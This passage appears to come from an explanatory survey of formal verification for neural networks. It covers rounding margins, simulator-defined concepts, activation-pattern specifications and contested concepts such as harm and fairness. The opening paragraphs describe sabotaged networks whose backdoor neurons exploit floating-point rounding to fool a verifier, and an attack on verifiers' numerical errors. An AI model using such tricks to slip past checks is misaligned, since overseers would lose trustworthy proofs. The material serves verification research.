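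These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such large differences. The result matters most when the verifier has to trust a network someone else supplied.

For ordinary networks, proving a rule with some margin would help account for rounding error. In ResNet18's head, each class score is the sum of 512 products and a constant. In standard single precision, rounding can change this score by at most about 0.003% of the sum of its terms' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. If a rule holds with a margin larger than the combined rounding errors, it also holds for the deployed head. The margin would be too small for the backdoor neurons, whose rounding errors are large because they add and subtract enormous numbers.

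The encoder's rounding errors don't affect proofs that start from activations, because the monitor checks the values the deployed encoder actually computed. But the optimisers used for such proofs can make numerical errors too. In the comparison by Szász and colleagues, an older attack that exploits such errors fooled three of the eight configurations they could run it on.

Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier. They expect such a verifier to need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier also follows. They also mention the option of using fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors.

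### Letting a simulator define the concept

A simulator can supply a definition without a detector. It turns a list of parameters, such as the position of a stop sign, the weather and the camera angle, into an image. Seshia and colleagues described an early version of this idea in 2018. They called the space of parameters the *semantic feature space* and required a network to give similar outputs for images of similar scenes. Like local robustness, this doesn't require the outputs to be correct.

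Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, go further and use the parameters to state what the right answer is. With *s* for the parameters and *R* for the simulator, the running example becomes

for all *s* in *S*, if *s* contains a stop sign, then *f*(*R*(*s*)) = "decelerate".

Whether a sign is present is now part of the input, so there are no missed signs or false alarms. The claim also covers combinations no tester thought of. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. If the simulator can vary both colours, a proof has to cover that combination.

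They suggest splitting the network into a perception part *p*, which recovers the parameters from the image, and a reasoning part, which decides what to do. For perception, the claim is

for all *s* in *S*, ‖*s* − *p*(*R*(*s*))‖ ≤ ε.

Engineers could prove this once and then check only the reasoning part against each country's traffic rules. They could leave out irrelevant parameters, such as decorative details.

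The solver needs the simulator written as a formula, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave the translation of realistic simulators to future work. In their example, the images are black and white, each obstacle is one white pixel, and the network must change direction if there is an obstacle in the lower half. That condition can be defined without a simulator, because "at least one pixel in the lower half is white" is already a formula over pixels. They report a successful proof in the paper's summary, but in the experiments section they postpone the results to a later version.

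Girard-Satabin and colleagues require the simulated images to be realistic and to represent the variety of cases the network will meet. This is demanding because a real photograph almost never matches a simulated image in every pixel, so practically every photograph is outside the input scope and the probability bound is 100%. A proof that also covers every image within some distance of a simulated one would help only if real photographs are within that distance.

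A simulator therefore removes detector errors but introduces differences between simulated and real images. The vehicle-distance problems in the 2026 competition avoid the translation step because their image generator is already a neural network, but this means the definition is once again a learned one.

### Activation patterns without names

Geng and colleagues use neither detectors nor simulators. For each digit, they list which of the network's neurons should be active (positive before the ReLU) and which should be inactive. A neuron goes on the first list if it is active for at least a share δ of the digit's training images, and on the second if it is active for at most 1 − δ of them. The two lists form a pattern, and an image follows it if every listed neuron is in the required state.

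This also makes verification easier, because the solver has to consider only one of the two linear pieces of each listed neuron. For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, the solver proved that the network classifies every possible image following the pattern as a 1. Geng and colleagues call this pattern a candidate "machine-checkable definition of digit 1".

The 84% coverage quoted for this method applies only to that digit, where 959 of 1,135 test images follow the pattern. Coverage for the other digits is between 71% and 82%. The table adds up the published counts for all 10,000 test images.

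| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Times an image follows another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

A smaller δ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer images follow the pattern. Some images can follow the patterns of two digits at once when δ = 1, but Geng and colleagues proved that no image can do so for any pair of digits when δ = 0.99.

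The probability bound works here too. Any handwritten 1 that the network misreads must be one that doesn't follow the pattern, so the proof limits the error rate on the test set to 176 in 1,135, or 15.5%. Counting the network's mistakes on these images would almost certainly give a much lower figure, but the proof covers all images with the pattern, including ones nobody has tested.

Results on small colour photographs were weaker. Geng and colleagues combined patterns with a limit on pixel changes and checked seven photographs, each against only one wrong class. With a limit of 0.12 and δ = 0.9, they verified three.

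*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) proposes identifying patterns and then verifying them, to check whether the observed links between patterns, inputs and predictions can be trusted. A solver can verify the link between a pattern and the network's prediction, but not that images with the pattern show the digit 1, because that depends on what a person sees. The pattern is also specific to one trained network, so engineers have to identify and verify a new pattern after retraining.

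### Concepts that people disagree about

Some researchers want formal guarantees for AI systems to cover "harm", although people agree much less about what counts as harm than about which photographs show a stop sign. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. Seshia is a co-author, despite his earlier doubts about specifying perception.

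Their proof would be relative to the world model, much as the proofs here are relative to the concept map. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about AI systems in the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of how those systems behave. The probability bound partly addresses this objection for stop signs, because engineers can measure how often the approximation fails. It addresses the objection less well for rare catastrophes, because nobody can collect thousands of independent examples of them.

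When people disagree about labels, the limit on failures also depends on whose labels are used. Suppose two panels of people label the same scenes as harmful or harmless, and a harm detector misses 2% of the scenes the first panel calls harmful and 12% of those the second does. If 1% of scenes fall outside *B*, the same proof limits failures to 3% by the first panel's standard and 13% by the second's. More data would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which panel is right.

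A formula doesn't settle such disputes either. Seshia and colleagues list several formal definitions of fairness. One kind requires that similar people get similar decisions, while demographic parity requires that each group have the same chance of a given decision. Suppose a bank approves only loan applicants above a certain income, and 60% of one group but only 40% of another earn that much. Applicants with the same income get the same decision, but the groups' approval rates are 60% and 40%. A solver could prove that the bank satisfies the first definition and violates the second.

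Both definitions can at least be inspected, unlike a detector trained on labels. Being able to inspect a definition is a good reason to prefer an explicit formula for a contested concept whenever one is available, even a crude one. The rule "keep at least two metres from every person" leaves out many kinds of harm a vehicle can cause, but people can see what it leaves out and argue about it.

If only learned detectors are available, engineers could train one for each panel and require the system to refuse an action if any detector classifies it as harmful. One proof would then cover every panel's standard, each with its own measured miss rate. But the system would refuse many actions that most people consider harmless, and someone would still have to decide whose standards to include.
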